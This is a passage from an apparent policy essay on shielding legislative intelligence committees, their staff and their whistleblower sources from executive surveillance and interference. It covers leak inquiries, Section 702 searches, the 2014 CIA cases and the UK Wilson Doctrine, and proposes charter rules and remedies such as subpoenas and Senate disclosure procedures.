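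A match would justify an interview before anything more intrusive. In the 2017 case, the former committee employee would have matched with all three reporters, and the interview that cleared the employee could have taken place years sooner. Prosecutors may reasonably fear that an interview will prompt a guilty person to delete messages, but they can first ask the company to preserve a copy, without reading the messages themselves.

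The drawback of the narrow search is that it would miss some leakers. A Post story prompted the demand for Wolfe's records, but his contact worked for another news organization, so a search limited to the Post's reporters would have missed that contact. The FBI's existing worries about that journalist's articles might or might not have supported a separate application. But the alternative is to let the executive collect the contacts of every aide who reads a document that later leaks, and an official who wanted those contacts could arrange the leak.

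When prosecutors apply for phone or email records, the chamber's chief lawyer should receive the application under seal the same day and be able to argue against it before the judge. The committee's chair and vice chair should also be told, unless one of them is a suspect. The committee's security director should not be told, because the director may be the suspect, as Wolfe was. If prosecutors have specific evidence that the chief lawyer's office would warn the suspect, the judge could appoint an outside lawyer with a security clearance to argue the committee's side.

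Each extra person who knows of the inquiry increases the risk of a tip-off, and the Justice Department will object on that ground. But the number of extra people is small, and the judge can punish a breach of the seal. An aide who learns of the inquiry can delete messages from a phone, but the phone company will still have its log.

The company should send the records to the chamber's lawyer and the court, not to the investigators. The lawyer would have ten days to mark privileged material, and the judge would settle disputes. For toll records, the lawyer could search for the reporters' numbers and pass on only the matches. In the 2017 inquiry, prosecutors took some care with the former employee's accounts. They limited the Google warrant to the period after the person left government and used a filter to separate out privileged material in the Apple account. But when the Justice Department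 runs the filter, executive employees still read the legislative material first, which the D.C. Circuit objected to in *Rayburn*.

A first nondisclosure order, which keeps the subject from learning of the demand for records, should last no more than 90 days. To extend it, prosecutors should have to give the judge new facts about that person and that investigation, and the chamber's lawyer should be able to reply. Secrecy should end within two weeks after investigators conclude that the person probably did nothing wrong. Otherwise, it should end after a year unless the judge finds a specific danger to someone's safety or to an imminent arrest. The notice should list the records investigators obtained, so that the overseer can warn any source whose number appears in them.

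The investigators should then seal or destroy whatever they no longer need. The FBI told the inspector general's staff that, years after the demands, it still held the congressional records from both inquiries in locked cabinets and restricted files, and that nobody could use them for any other purpose. The people in those records cannot verify this, so the court should hold any copy that a later trial or appeal might require.

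## Limiting intelligence collection on legislators and their sources

Prosecutors have to go to a company to get an overseer's phone records. An intelligence agency may already have the content of the overseer's communications, because it can capture them by monitoring a foreigner the overseer talks to or the work computer of an official who writes to the overseer.

### Incidental collection

Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, American phone and internet companies must give intelligence agencies the messages of targeted foreigners abroad. No judge approves the individual targets. Agencies may not use this law to target Americans, but if a targeted foreigner emails an American, the agencies get that email. Members of the U.S. Senate (2014) cited a Washington Post examination of more than 100,000 intercepted communications, which found that 90 percent of the account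 holders were not targets.

Legislators are especially exposed to this incidental collection because talking to foreign officials is part of their job. A senator deciding how to vote on an arms sale, for example, may call the buyer's ambassador.

In 2015, while Congress was debating President Obama's nuclear agreement with Iran, the National Security Agency (NSA) picked up some of the Israeli government's private conversations with members of Congress, Adam Entous and Danny Yadron reported in The Wall Street Journal. The NSA had been monitoring Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, who opposed the agreement. White House officials thought the intercepts could help them counter Netanyahu's lobbying but did not want a record of having asked for them, so they let the NSA decide what to send. The NSA removed lawmakers' names from its reports.

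The story relied on unnamed current and former officials and did not show that the NSA had targeted a legislator. But if the story is accurate, the White House was reading about members' private discussions of a vote it was trying to win.

### Masking and the Gates procedures

In reports on a foreigner's messages, agencies normally replace an American's name with a general description, a practice they call masking. A reader who needs the name can ask the agency to reveal it. *ICPG 107.1*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), sets common rules for such requests, but stricter rules apply to Congress.

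According to ODNI's *“Gates Procedures,” dating to 1992, Released For First Time*, the stricter rules began with a 1992 letter in which Robert Gates, then Director of Central Intelligence, recorded promises already made to Congress. Unless an exception applies, an agency needs ODNI's approval before it shares the name of a legislator or congressional aide within the executive branch. In January 2017, ODNI replaced the Gates procedures with *ICD 112 Annex A* (2017), which keeps the same approach and suggests using a generic term such as "Member of U.S. Congress". The annex covers current members, their staff and committee staff, paid or unpaid.

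The definition includes the word "current," so it does not cover an aide who quit last month. It also does not cover the committee's sources, who have only the ordinary protection for Americans.

Masking a name often fails to hide who the person is. If a report describes a "Member of U.S. Congress" promising an ambassador to attack a missile program's budget at Thursday's hearing, anyone who watches the hearing can work out the name. The agency also keeps the original messages, with the names in them, in its database.

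Having ODNI as the approving office is also awkward for overseers. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then its director, revoked the clearances of at least two congressional aides. No public evidence shows that she misused the masking rules, but an overseer in a dispute with the director would have to trust the director's office not to circulate names.

### Searching stored messages by name

An analyst with access to the stored messages can search for a senator's name and read the results without needing a report or an unmasking request. In 2014 James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, confirmed that agencies had searched Section 702 data using Americans' identifiers, according to Roll Call's *Intelligence Director Appears to Concede NSA Searched Communications* (2014).

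The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises the program in secret, described such searches in an April 2023 opinion that the government released that July. In June 2022 an FBI analyst ran four searches using only the last names of a US senator and a state senator. The analyst had information that a foreign intelligence service was targeting both, but Justice Department reviewers decided that the searches did not meet the required standard of being reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. The opinion named neither legislator.

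Congress responded to many improper FBI searches with the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024. The Act requires the FBI's deputy director to approve any search that uses an elected official's name. If the official is a member of Congress, the FBI must then promptly tell the member, congressional leaders, and the heads of the intelligence committees. The FBI director may delay telling the member if doing so would impede an investigation. Except in an emergency, the FBI needs the member's consent for a search done only to prepare a briefing that warns the member about a foreign threat.

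These rules would have made the 2022 search harder to run and hide. But the duty to notify covers only searches of the data for members, so the FBI can search it for a committee's chief investigator without telling the committee. The duty also binds only the FBI. The CIA and the NSA, which an intelligence committee spends much of its time investigating, can search the same program's data under their own court-approved procedures.

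The 2024 Act renewed Section 702 only until April 2026. Congress moved the deadline from April 20 to April 30 (Broadband Breakfast, *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline*, 2026), and later into June. Section 702 lapsed on June 12, a day after the House rejected another short extension by 198 votes to 218. Collection has continued because the court approved another year of it on March 17, 2026, and the law lets an approved program run until its certification expires (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026). The court approves the search procedures along with the collection, so the protections for members should also last until the certification expires.

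Their replacement is unsettled. In April the House passed a renewal to 2029 that would have required monthly reviews of every FBI search for an American, but in June the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking it up, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. In late November Senator Mark Warner said a renewal could pass in 2026 only as part of a larger bill. Reform groups want a separate vote on requiring a warrant.

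The court's March ruling also exposed a problem with any rule based on searches. The ruling was still secret in late October, but IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* summarizes press accounts of it. Analysts had been using filters to narrow existing results to one American's messages without the approvals, written reasons and records that the 2024 Act requires. The court reportedly decided that this filtering counts as a search for that person, and the Justice Department is said to be appealing. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical commentary, points out that unlogged searches would also be missed by audits and left out of the annual count.

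An analyst could therefore have run a lawful search on an ambassador and filtered the results for one senator without triggering the duty to tell that senator. There is no public account of anyone doing this to a member of Congress. A coalition of civil liberties groups claims that agencies have abused Section 702 to spy on members and their staff, but the passage quoted in Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?* gives no details.

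### The whistleblower emails of 2014

On March 19, 2014, eight days after Senator Feinstein accused the CIA of spying on her committee, CIA security officials contacted Charles McCullough, the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community. His office, which is separate from the CIA's own inspector general, takes complaints from across the intelligence agencies. The officials told him that routine counterintelligence monitoring of government computers had led to an inquiry, and that the CIA had obtained emails between a member of his staff and congressional staff.

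McCullough's employee was Daniel Meyer, whose job was to help whistleblowers and protect them from retaliation. McCullough reported the matter to the leaders of both intelligence committees in two classified notices, dated March 28 and March 31. "Most of these emails concerned pending and developing whistleblower complaints," he wrote, as quoted in Sharyl Attkisson's *CIA intercepted Congressional emails about whistleblowers in 2014* (2018).

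CIA security staff had put excerpts from the emails into a report, which went to the heads of the Office of Security and the Counterintelligence Center. Those two officials briefed the CIA's deputy director, its deputy executive director and the chiefs of staff to the director and his deputy. The agency's leaders could therefore learn about complaints that employees were still preparing.

McCullough considered the monitoring "lawful and justified" for counterintelligence. But he was not confident that congressional staff knew the CIA might read their messages to Meyer, and he worried about a "chilling effect" on whistleblowers, according to Just Security.

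One of the emails may have concerned the Senate committee's investigation of the CIA's detention and interrogation program. Taylor and Landay's *After CIA Gets Secret Whistleblower Email, Congress Worries About More Spying* cites unnamed sources who said that Meyer had written to Senator Chuck Grassley's office about a CIA official who suffered retaliation after cooperating with the committee. The email reportedly alleged that David Buckley, the CIA's inspector general, had failed to investigate properly. The sources said that Buckley obtained this confidential complaint about himself and approached McCullough about it. At the time, Buckley was investigating the CIA's search of the committee's files.

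In June 2014 Grassley and Senator Ron Wyden asked Clapper how agencies would protect such messages as they expanded their monitoring of clearance holders, though the senators accepted that some extra monitoring could be appropriate (Wyden and Grassley 2014). Clapper replied on July 25 that if monitoring staff came across a protected disclosure, "there is no intention for such disclosure to be reported to agency leadership". Grassley's office noted that some of the safeguards Clapper described were still under development.

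John Solomon calls that assurance false in his Hill column *Falsehood shames Clapper, Brennan and pledge to protect whistleblowers*. Clapper's wording is partly defensible, because he described an intention and limited it to insider threat programs, while the CIA had called its monitoring counterintelligence. But McCullough had alerted him four months earlier that excerpts from such emails had reached CIA leaders.

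The public waited more than four years to see the notices. Grassley asked for their declassification on April 14, 2014, and again on April 5, 2017, when he also formally challenged their classification. A month later, Grassley (2017) told the Senate he would object to quick approval of the CIA's nominee for general counsel until the agency answered. Grassley (2018) complained in a letter that the inspector general's office had ignored a one-year deadline and that the notices did not appear to contain intelligence sources or methods. A new inspector general, Michael Atkinson, had them declassified within two weeks of that letter, according to *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community Delivers Declassified Congressional Notifications* (Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, 2018). Grassley published them on November 1.

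A Just Security article argued that the monitoring was probably illegal under a law that cuts off the pay of officials who stop federal employees from contacting Congress. That argument is weak because, by the article's own account, Congress passed the law nine months after the notices. The law also punishes officials for preventing contact, but the CIA had read messages that were reaching Congress.

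In May 2026, CIA operations officer James Erdman III made a similar allegation, testifying to a Senate committee that the CIA had illegally monitored the computers and phones of a group of investigators working for the Director of National Intelligence, including their contacts with whistleblowers. Grassley (2026) asked the inspector general to review the claim. Erdman has not proved it publicly, and the CIA disputed that he was appearing as a whistleblower.

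### Why protecting the committee's end is not enough

An agency can obtain a committee's correspondence without touching the committee's network by monitoring the computer of the person writing to it. Suppose a committee owns its computers, encrypts its files and gives no agency access to its server. If an engineer on a secret program writes to the committee from a work computer, user activity monitoring on that computer can record the engineer's typing before it is encrypted, along with the address and the time.

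Security staff can identify possible whistleblowers without reading their messages if an alert goes off whenever someone writes to an oversight committee's address. They can then look up which files each of those people opened that week and make a good guess at the complaint.

An agency can't stop monitoring its employees, because a spy could label a message "congressional complaint" and attach the names of informants. But software can automatically separate mail sent to a fixed list of addresses, such as those of the oversight committee and the inspectors general, and lock its contents. The software could still alert security staff to an unusually large attachment, but the staff would need permission from someone outside the agency to open the message.

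### The Wilson Doctrine

In the United Kingdom, the protection began as a promise by Prime Minister Harold Wilson, who told the House of Commons in November 1966 that the government would not tap its members' phones. He said that if the policy had to change, he would tell the House when he thought national security allowed it. A prime minister could therefore have ended the protection in secret and announced it years later.

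Two parliamentarians, Caroline Lucas and Jenny Jones, and a former member of the Commons, George Galloway, brought a case on the Wilson Doctrine to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. In October 2015 the tribunal ruled that the doctrine had no legal force and did not cover incidental collection.

Parliament put a version of it into the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. A minister who wants to intercept a legislator's communications needs approval from both the prime minister and a judicial commissioner, a senior judge who reviews warrants. The same applies to a warrant to select a legislator's messages from material an agency has collected in bulk, so British law covers some searches that the American rules on masking miss. The act protects members of the Commons, the Lords and the devolved legislatures. A 2024 amendment lets the prime minister name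 up to five ministers to decide urgent cases when he or she is incapacitated or cannot communicate securely.

Requiring the prime minister's approval stops a junior officer, or an agency chief with a grudge, from acting alone, and prevents the prime minister from later blaming subordinates. It offers little protection when the prime minister wants the information, perhaps because the legislator is leading a rebellion in the governing party. The commissioner provides some protection then, but only by reviewing the government's own account of the case. The legislator has no chance to reply, and Parliament can't hold anyone responsible for a warrant it doesn't know about.

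The American rule on FBI searches has a similar weakness. The 2024 Act is meant to keep political appointees out of the approval process, yet it gives the most sensitive approvals to the FBI's deputy director, a post that a president can fill with an ally. Career agents traditionally held the post, but in 2025 it went to Dan Bongino, a political commentator and former Secret Service agent who had never worked for the bureau.

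### Legislators whom foreign services target

Foreign intelligence services try to recruit and manipulate legislators. Around 2015 the FBI warned Representative Eric Swalwell about a suspected Chinese operative, Christine Fang, who had raised money for his campaign. He broke off contact, and officials did not accuse him of wrongdoing. In January 2022 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned Parliament about Christine Lee, a lawyer it said was secretly working for the Chinese Communist Party. She denied it. A rule that prevented such warnings would leave legislators worse off, because they can't take precautions against someone they have no reason to suspect.

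Agents can often investigate without searching for the legislator's name. If they know which foreign officer is involved, they can search for that officer's accounts and read any messages about the legislator. The FBI analyst seems to have faced a harder situation in 2022. The bureau knew which service was interested but might not have known which accounts it was using, so searching for the legislator could have been the quickest way to find those accounts.

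Asking the legislator for consent solves most of that problem. A senator who hears that a foreign intelligence service is interested in her will usually want the FBI to look, and she can limit the search to certain months or contacts. If she refuses, or if agents suspect that she is cooperating with the foreign service, they should ask a judge for permission.

Warning a legislator about a foreign threat can also intimidate them. An official who says "we know about your calls with the ambassador" is telling an overseer that the executive knows what was said. To reduce this risk, a legislator from the other party should also attend the briefing, and the agency should leave a written copy with the chamber's security office. The briefer should describe the foreign threat and leave out the member's opinions, votes and private life.

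### Rules for a charter

A designer can bar searches by name, require court approval, make agencies notify the committee, or give sources a way to report outside the agency's network. The table applies each rule to the three American cases.

| Rule | NSA reports on Netanyahu's lobbying | FBI search for a senator | CIA capture of whistleblower emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar on searches by name | No effect, because members were talking to the target | Stops the search | No effect if software flagged the emails |
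| Prior approval by a court | No effect | A judge must see evidence first | Works only if the rule covers work email |
| Notice to the committee | Members learn that the White House is reading about them | The senator can object afterwards | McCullough gave notice, but CIA leaders already knew |
| Reporting channel outside the agency | No effect | No effect | Keeps the emails away from the CIA |

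Agents should be barred from searching for overseers by name unless the person consents or the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves. A complete ban would block a warning the legislator wants and protect an aide who works for a foreign service. The court should require probable cause to believe that the overseer is knowingly working for a foreign power, or specific evidence of a foreign operation against an overseer whom agents cannot safely ask for consent. In an emergency, agents could search first and apply within three days, but they would have to destroy the results if the judge refused.

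A rule limiting searches for overseers' messages has to cover committee staff as well as members, every intelligence agency, and data collected outside Section 702. It should define a search as any step that picks out an overseer's messages, including applying a filter. Otherwise an analyst could, without typing a name, ask an AI tool to summarize everything an ambassador discussed with Congress. A charter for one oversight body would cover perhaps a few dozen people, which limits the extra work that agencies will object to. The constitutional objection is also weaker than it is for clearances, because Congress has required court approval for some national security surveillance since 1978.

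Incidental collection involves no search, so it needs a rule about how the material is used. The Journal reported that a 2011 NSA directive required staff to destroy direct communications between surveillance targets and members of Congress, unless the NSA's director found significant foreign intelligence in them. A charter could extend that rule to every agency and to communications with committee staff, and let the court grant exceptions. Analysts could still report what the ambassador's government was planning without describing how a senator intended to vote.

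Agencies should notify the chair and vice chair each time they search for an overseer or reveal an overseer's name in a report. If one of those two is the suspect, the judge could choose another leader to receive the notice. Agencies should also send a quarterly count of reports that refer to overseers by a generic term. Grassley's experience shows why the charter needs a publication deadline. He knew what had happened in 2014 but couldn't discuss the classified details publicly. An agency could have 90 days to produce an unclassified version or explain to the court what harm publication would do.

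The reporting channel is the most practical protection for sources. Under the usual route in federal law, an intelligence employee takes an urgent complaint to an inspector general, who has 14 days to assess it. The agency's head then has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. Congress has since given inspectors general more authority to decide which complaints count as urgent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*. But the complaint still passes through the office of the person it may accuse, and it can also stall. In a February 2026 letter to ODNI's lawyers, Whistleblower Aid (2026) was still trying to get an intelligence whistleblower's disclosure to Congress, even though its client had gone to the inspector general first.

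A protected channel would let a source report directly to the committee. The committee could run a secure room in the Capitol, staffed by cleared employees, where the source could describe classified matters in person. To arrange a visit, the source would call from a personal phone and give only a name and a time. If the committee needed documents, it would request them from the agency as part of a larger batch, so the source would not have to carry anything out of the building.

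A visit to the Capitol might give a source away, so the committee should also interview employees who haven't asked to talk. Every quarter, it could interview 30 of a program's 600 employees, including anyone who has asked to talk and choosing most of the 30 at random. The agency would know who attended but not who volunteered. If one of the 30 had volunteered, an official with no other evidence would have a 1 in 30 chance of guessing correctly. The interviews would take up the program's time, and the committee's staff would hear many ordinary office complaints, but they would also hear from employees who would never have called.

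## Detecting interference and answering it

A charter can forbid an agency from searching a committee's files or stalling clearances for the committee's staff. The committee still has to detect violations and find a response that the agency will care about.

### Why interference is hard to see

The agency holds most of the evidence of interference. The CIA's systems recorded its search of the Senate committee's drive in January 2014, and the committee found out because the CIA's director told the committee's leaders. When a clearance takes ten months, the committee can see the delay, but the emails that would explain it are on the agency's servers.

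Secrecy also makes it harder to complain. A senator who thinks a program is hiding records can't describe the program to most colleagues, let alone to voters. Senator Grassley needed more than four years to get two notices about the CIA and whistleblowers' emails published. There is even less evidence when an agency has frightened an aide off a subject, because the aide has a reason to keep quiet and may sincerely believe that the question wasn't worth asking.

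Honest agencies also lose applications, cancel meetings and restart servers at bad moments, so a committee needs to know how an agency normally treats it before a dispute begins.

### Signs a committee can track

The chamber's security office could keep most of the records, since it already processes the staff's clearances.

The committee could record the date of every stage of each clearance application, whether the applicant works for the majority or the minority, and what the applicant will investigate. It could track briefings in the same way. In October 2025, a select group of Republican senators received the legal justification for military strikes on alleged Venezuelan drug boats in a classified briefing that excluded Democrats, according to Roll Call's *Warner demands intel sharing after secret GOP Venezuela briefing* (2025). A reporter uncovered that briefing, but a running list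 by party and subject would help the committee notice less dramatic differences.

Staff should log any unexplained change in access, such as a closed compartment, a disabled account or a document that has vanished from an index, along with what they had asked for in the two weeks before it. On a shared network, the committee's technician can match each administrator login to an approved job and ask about any that don't match.

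Deterrence is the hardest form of interference to measure, but the committee can list every request it drops or narrows after an agency objects. The person who made the request would write down why. Many of these entries will be harmless, because agencies sometimes have good objections. The vice chair should also read the list, in case the chair is yielding to agency pressure.

Tracking more signs also produces more false alarms. If a committee tracks 20 unrelated measures, and each has a 5 percent chance of looking suspicious in a year when nobody has done anything wrong, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will look suspicious that year.

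### What a slow clearance can prove

Suppose eight people apply for clearances during one Congress. Four will investigate a secret program, and they wait 150, 190, 240 and 300 days, an average of 220. The other four will work on unrelated subjects, and they wait 120, 160, 170 and 210 days, an average of 165. The first group waits 55 days longer on average, which makes it look as though the agency is delaying their clearances.

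To test this, the committee can calculate how often chance alone would produce such a gap. There are 70 ways to divide eight people into two groups of four, and in 7 of them the first group's average exceeds the second's by at least 55 days. So if the agency treated everyone alike, the committee would still see a gap this large about one time in ten.

The result also depends heavily on one applicant, who waited 300 days. That applicant may have lived abroad for years, which would give investigators more to check. Without that case, the gap shrinks to 28 days, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance one time in five.

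Smaller offices can learn almost nothing this way. With two applicants in each group, the most extreme possible result is that both of the program's investigators wait longer than both of the others, and that happens by chance one time in six. If waiting times vary as much as in this example, a committee would need roughly 15 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a real delay of 55 days, and reaching that number could take several Congresses.

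Committees can pool their figures, but the dates of each stage in a case are often more useful than average clearance times. If investigators finished an applicant's file in March and the adjudicator did not open it until August, the committee can ask about the delay without any statistics, and the answer may show whether anyone interfered.

### How earlier cases came to light and what followed

| Case | What the executive did | How it came to light | Who investigated or ruled | Penalty |
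|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 leak inquiry | FBI asked members about polygraphs and phone logs | Agents approached members openly | No known review of the requests | None |
| 2006 Jefferson search | FBI read legislative papers in a House office | Agents searched openly | D.C. Circuit | Government had to return privileged papers |
| 2010 document removal | CIA took back 926 documents | Committee staff objected | White House | None, but a promise not to repeat it |
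| 2014 drive search | CIA searched the committee's drive and read emails | Brennan told the committee's leaders | CIA inspector general, then the Accountability Board | None, but a private apology |
| 2014 whistleblower emails | CIA obtained emails with congressional staff | CIA told McCullough, who told the committees | McCullough's office | None known |
| 2015 Iran debate | NSA reported on members' talks with Israeli officials | Officials told a newspaper | No published findings | None known |
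| 2017–18 records demands | Prosecutors sought records of 2 members and 43 staff | Press reports in 2021 | Justice Department inspector general | None known, but a stricter policy |
| 2022 name search | FBI analyst searched for a US senator | Justice Department reviewers caught it | The department and the surveillance court | None published, but a stricter law |
| Arctic Frost | Investigators subpoenaed toll records of 20 Republicans | Grassley published an FBI document in 2025 | Congressional committees | FBI fired some agents under a new president |
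| 2025 revocations | Gabbard revoked the clearances of at least two aides | She announced it | No known outside inquiry | None |
| 2026 search history | Justice Department logged what members read | Press photographers | House Democrats asked the inspector general to act | None known |

A committee's staff caught hidden interference themselves only in 2010. Committees learned of the other hidden cases from a journalist, a whistleblower or the executive branch. After 2014, the CIA accepted advice to involve its congressional affairs office from the start in any similar incident. That should make early notice to Congress more likely, although the agency still decides whether to give it.

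The dismissals after Arctic Frost offer little reassurance, because although they may have been punishment for an intrusion on Congress, they look at least as much like revenge. They happened under FBI Director Kash Patel, whose own records prosecutors had sought in 2017, and they removed agents who had worked on an investigation of the president who appointed him.

### Protest and outside audit

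Any member can protest, and a protest can bring results within days. On October 5, 2001, amid complaints about leaks, President George W. Bush limited classified briefings to eight congressional leaders. Members of both parties objected, and the administration suspended the order five days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Informing Congress*.

That protest united nearly all of Congress against a rule that affected most members. Protest is weaker when the president can treat it as the other party's complaint, or when he wants to keep the official responsible. After the CIA's inspector general reported on the 2014 search, two Democrats on the Senate committee called for Brennan to resign. The White House replied that he still had the president's confidence (Dilanian, 2014, *Senate demands public accounting from John Brennan over CIA spying*). He stayed until the end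 of the administration.

An audit takes months but produces evidence. The Senate committee's rules, as printed in the Congressional Record (2017), provide for an in-house audit staff. The chair and vice chair must jointly authorize each audit project, so either can block it. The committee could also ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO can normally sue an agency that withholds records, but the law bars it from suing over activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.

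The House's intelligence bill for 2027 would bar agencies from hiding financial information from the intelligence committees, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*. That would strengthen an auditor's position when an agency refuses to supply figures, but someone would still have to enforce the ban.

### Subpoenas and contempt

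If an agency refuses to produce records, the committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand them over. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Rules Current with S Res 400* allow the vice chairman, who comes from the minority, to sign a subpoena only after the committee has authorized it. In practice, the minority needs at least one vote from the majority.

A witness who defies a subpoena can face prosecution for contempt of Congress. The chamber votes to refer the case, and a federal prosecutor decides whether to take it to a grand jury. In June 2012 the House held Attorney General Eric Holder in contempt for withholding documents about a gun-trafficking investigation. The Justice Department, which Holder ran, declined to prosecute him. Prosecutors charged Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, two Trump advisers who defied a House investigation of the January 6 attack,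 but by then Trump had left office.

Congress can also arrest people itself, but it has not done so since the 1930s, and its officers would have trouble taking a CIA official out of a guarded headquarters. The remaining option is to ask a court to enforce the subpoena. A House committee subpoenaed former White House counsel Don McGahn in April 2019 and heard his testimony in June 2021, after the Congress that subpoenaed him had ended.

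### Nominations, money and expiring powers

Senators can hurt an agency sooner by refusing to confirm the people it wants. A single senator can slow a nomination by objecting to the Senate's usual shortcuts, although a determined majority can still confirm the nominee. When Grassley used this tactic on the CIA's nominee for general counsel in 2017, the Senate confirmed her within weeks, and the notices he wanted stayed secret for more than a year afterward.

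The Senate may soon lose its vote on who becomes general counsel at the CIA and at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The Senate intelligence committee's own 2027 bill would end those votes, according to a statement by Senator Ron Wyden in Gorge News Center's *Wyden Votes ‘No’ on Flawed 2027 Intelligence Authorization Act* (2026). These lawyers advise on secret activities that could be illegal, and in 2014 lawyers in the CIA's office ordered the search of the committee's drive. Presidents can also temporarily avoid a confirmation fight by appointing an acting official.

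Congress can respond by letting one of the executive's powers expire. In June 2026, Trump's choice of Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies further endangered the renewal of Section 702 (Caldwell, 2026, *Storm Clouds Over Spy Power Talks in Congress*). By June 12 the White House had made a nomination intended to end the dispute, according to *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight* (DiMolfetta, 2026). That suggests the pressure worked, although members were also arguing about warrants. The lapse itself had less effect because an earlier court approval let the surveillance continue.

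Withholding money is a more general response. Under the resolution that created the Senate committee, the Senate should not fund an intelligence activity until it has passed a bill authorizing that activity. But the rule exempts continuing resolutions, the stopgap bills Congress passes when its regular budget is late, so an agency in a dispute with the committee can often wait for one.

Cutting off a whole agency would also damage work that the committee supports. The administration asked for $81.9 billion for national intelligence in fiscal year 2027, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Congress more often adds a narrow condition. For example, S. 4615 would forbid using intelligence money to move one Homeland Security office into a building the department doesn't own. Such a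 condition becomes law only if both chambers pass it and the president signs it, or Congress overrides his veto, so it may take effect a year after the interference.

### Lawsuits

Unlike a committee, a court can order an official to stop. But a committee usually needs its chamber's permission to sue, and members of the president's party may refuse to give it. When Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, proposed legal action over redactions in the Epstein files, a single Republican's objection blocked his resolution, according to KERO's *'Reckless political stunt': GOP senator blocks Schumer's Epstein resolution*. Schumer could have sought an ordinary vote, but he would have needed Republican support.

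The statute that lets the Senate enforce its subpoenas in court exempts executive officials who refuse to comply on the basis of a government privilege. The Supreme Court also held in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) that individual legislators generally cannot sue over an injury to Congress as an institution. In 2025, Congress gave senators a right to damages over secret phone searches but took it away within three months.

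Even a favorable court ruling may come too late to undo the harm. Representative Jefferson waited more than a year for the ruling that returned his privileged papers. A judge can order an agency to delete a list of a committee's sources, but the officials who read it will still know the names.

### Releasing a secret over the president's objection

Section 8 of Senate Resolution 400, the committee's founding resolution, gives the Senate a way to publish classified information that the president wants to keep secret. The version in the Congressional Record sets out these steps:

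1. Any member of the committee can request a vote on disclosure, and the committee must meet to hold it within five days.
2. If a majority votes to publish classified information that came from the executive, and the executive wants it kept secret, the committee consults the Senate's majority and minority leaders and then notifies the president.
3. The president has five days to object. He must do so personally and in writing, give reasons, and certify that the threat to the national interest outweighs any public interest in disclosure. If he doesn't, the committee may publish.
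4. If he objects, the committee can vote to send the question to the full Senate. The two party leaders can also send it there jointly.
5. The Senate debates in closed session and then votes in public without revealing the secret. It can approve disclosure, forbid it, or return the decision to the committee.

The Senate must vote by the ninth day it sits after the committee reports the dispute. If it sits four days a week and the leaders respond promptly, the whole process takes about a month. But a recess stops the count of sitting days, and the resolution sets no deadline for consulting the leaders. A charter should limit that consultation to two or three days.

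As of August 2014, the full Senate had apparently never voted under Section 8, according to Point of Order (2014), a blog on congressional law. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) describes the procedure but gives no example of its use.

In 1976, just before the resolution was adopted, the investigative committee that preceded the present one voted 8 to 3 to publish the total intelligence budget. President Gerald Ford objected, and the committee voted 6 to 5 to refer the matter to the full Senate, whose leaders decided not to bring it up during that Congress. The present committee recommended disclosure in 1977 by only 9 votes to 8, even though President Jimmy Carter did not object, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Whether Disclosure of Funds for the Intelligence Activities of the United States*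 (1977).

The intelligence budget total nevertheless stayed secret for most of the next 30 years. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Spending* reports that both chambers voted several times against publishing it. Congress required yearly disclosure in a 2007 bill that passed the Senate 85 to 8 and the House 371 to 40, according to the National Coalition for History. Given how long legislators hesitated over one number, they are unlikely to publish an operational secret quickly.

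The power might still be useful as a threat. Kate Martin, who directed a civil liberties group, told the Anchorage Daily News (2013) that members could use it as a bargaining tool. But the newspaper also found that two members of the committee, Wyden and Tom Coburn, did not know the power existed. When Senator Bob Graham asked the committee in 2003 to release more of the inquiry into the September 11 attacks, its leaders refused by letter without holding a vote.

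The House committee has a similar procedure, which its majority used in January 2018 to approve the release of a memo criticizing the FBI's investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election. The majority also voted against releasing the minority's reply (Federation of American Scientists, 2018). The procedure can therefore help a president's allies attack an agency as well as help overseers resist one. A charter should require the committee to vote on both sides' accounts together.

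Section 8 also covers only information the committee already has, so the committee cannot use it to force an agency to reveal its logs. But the president can object only to the release of classified information that the executive supplied. The committee could therefore probably publish its own count of late clearances and cancelled visits by a simple vote. Publishing that count is usually the better first step, because it shows the interference without revealing the program.

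### Who investigates and who prosecutes

The executive branch decides whether to charge its own officers, and in 2014 the Justice Department declined even to investigate the CIA employees who had searched the committee's computers. A Senate aide told Dilanian that the employees escaped charges partly because those computers were on a network the CIA was allowed to monitor. The agency's control of the computers had also helped make the search possible.

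The Senate's bill for 2027 would require an agency's general counsel to tell the intelligence committees after referring a current or former intelligence employee to the Justice Department. That requirement would not have covered the CIA's 2014 crimes report, which accused Senate staff. A charter should also require notice when an agency accuses overseers, except when a judge agrees that notice would endanger the investigation.

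An inspector general can start within days and already has access to the agency's people and records. Buckley's work on the 2014 search shows how much an inspector general can find. But inspectors general can't prosecute, and the CIA's director can stop an inquiry on national security grounds if he explains why to the committees. Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general across the government in January 2025. A judge later found that the dismissals broke the law but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

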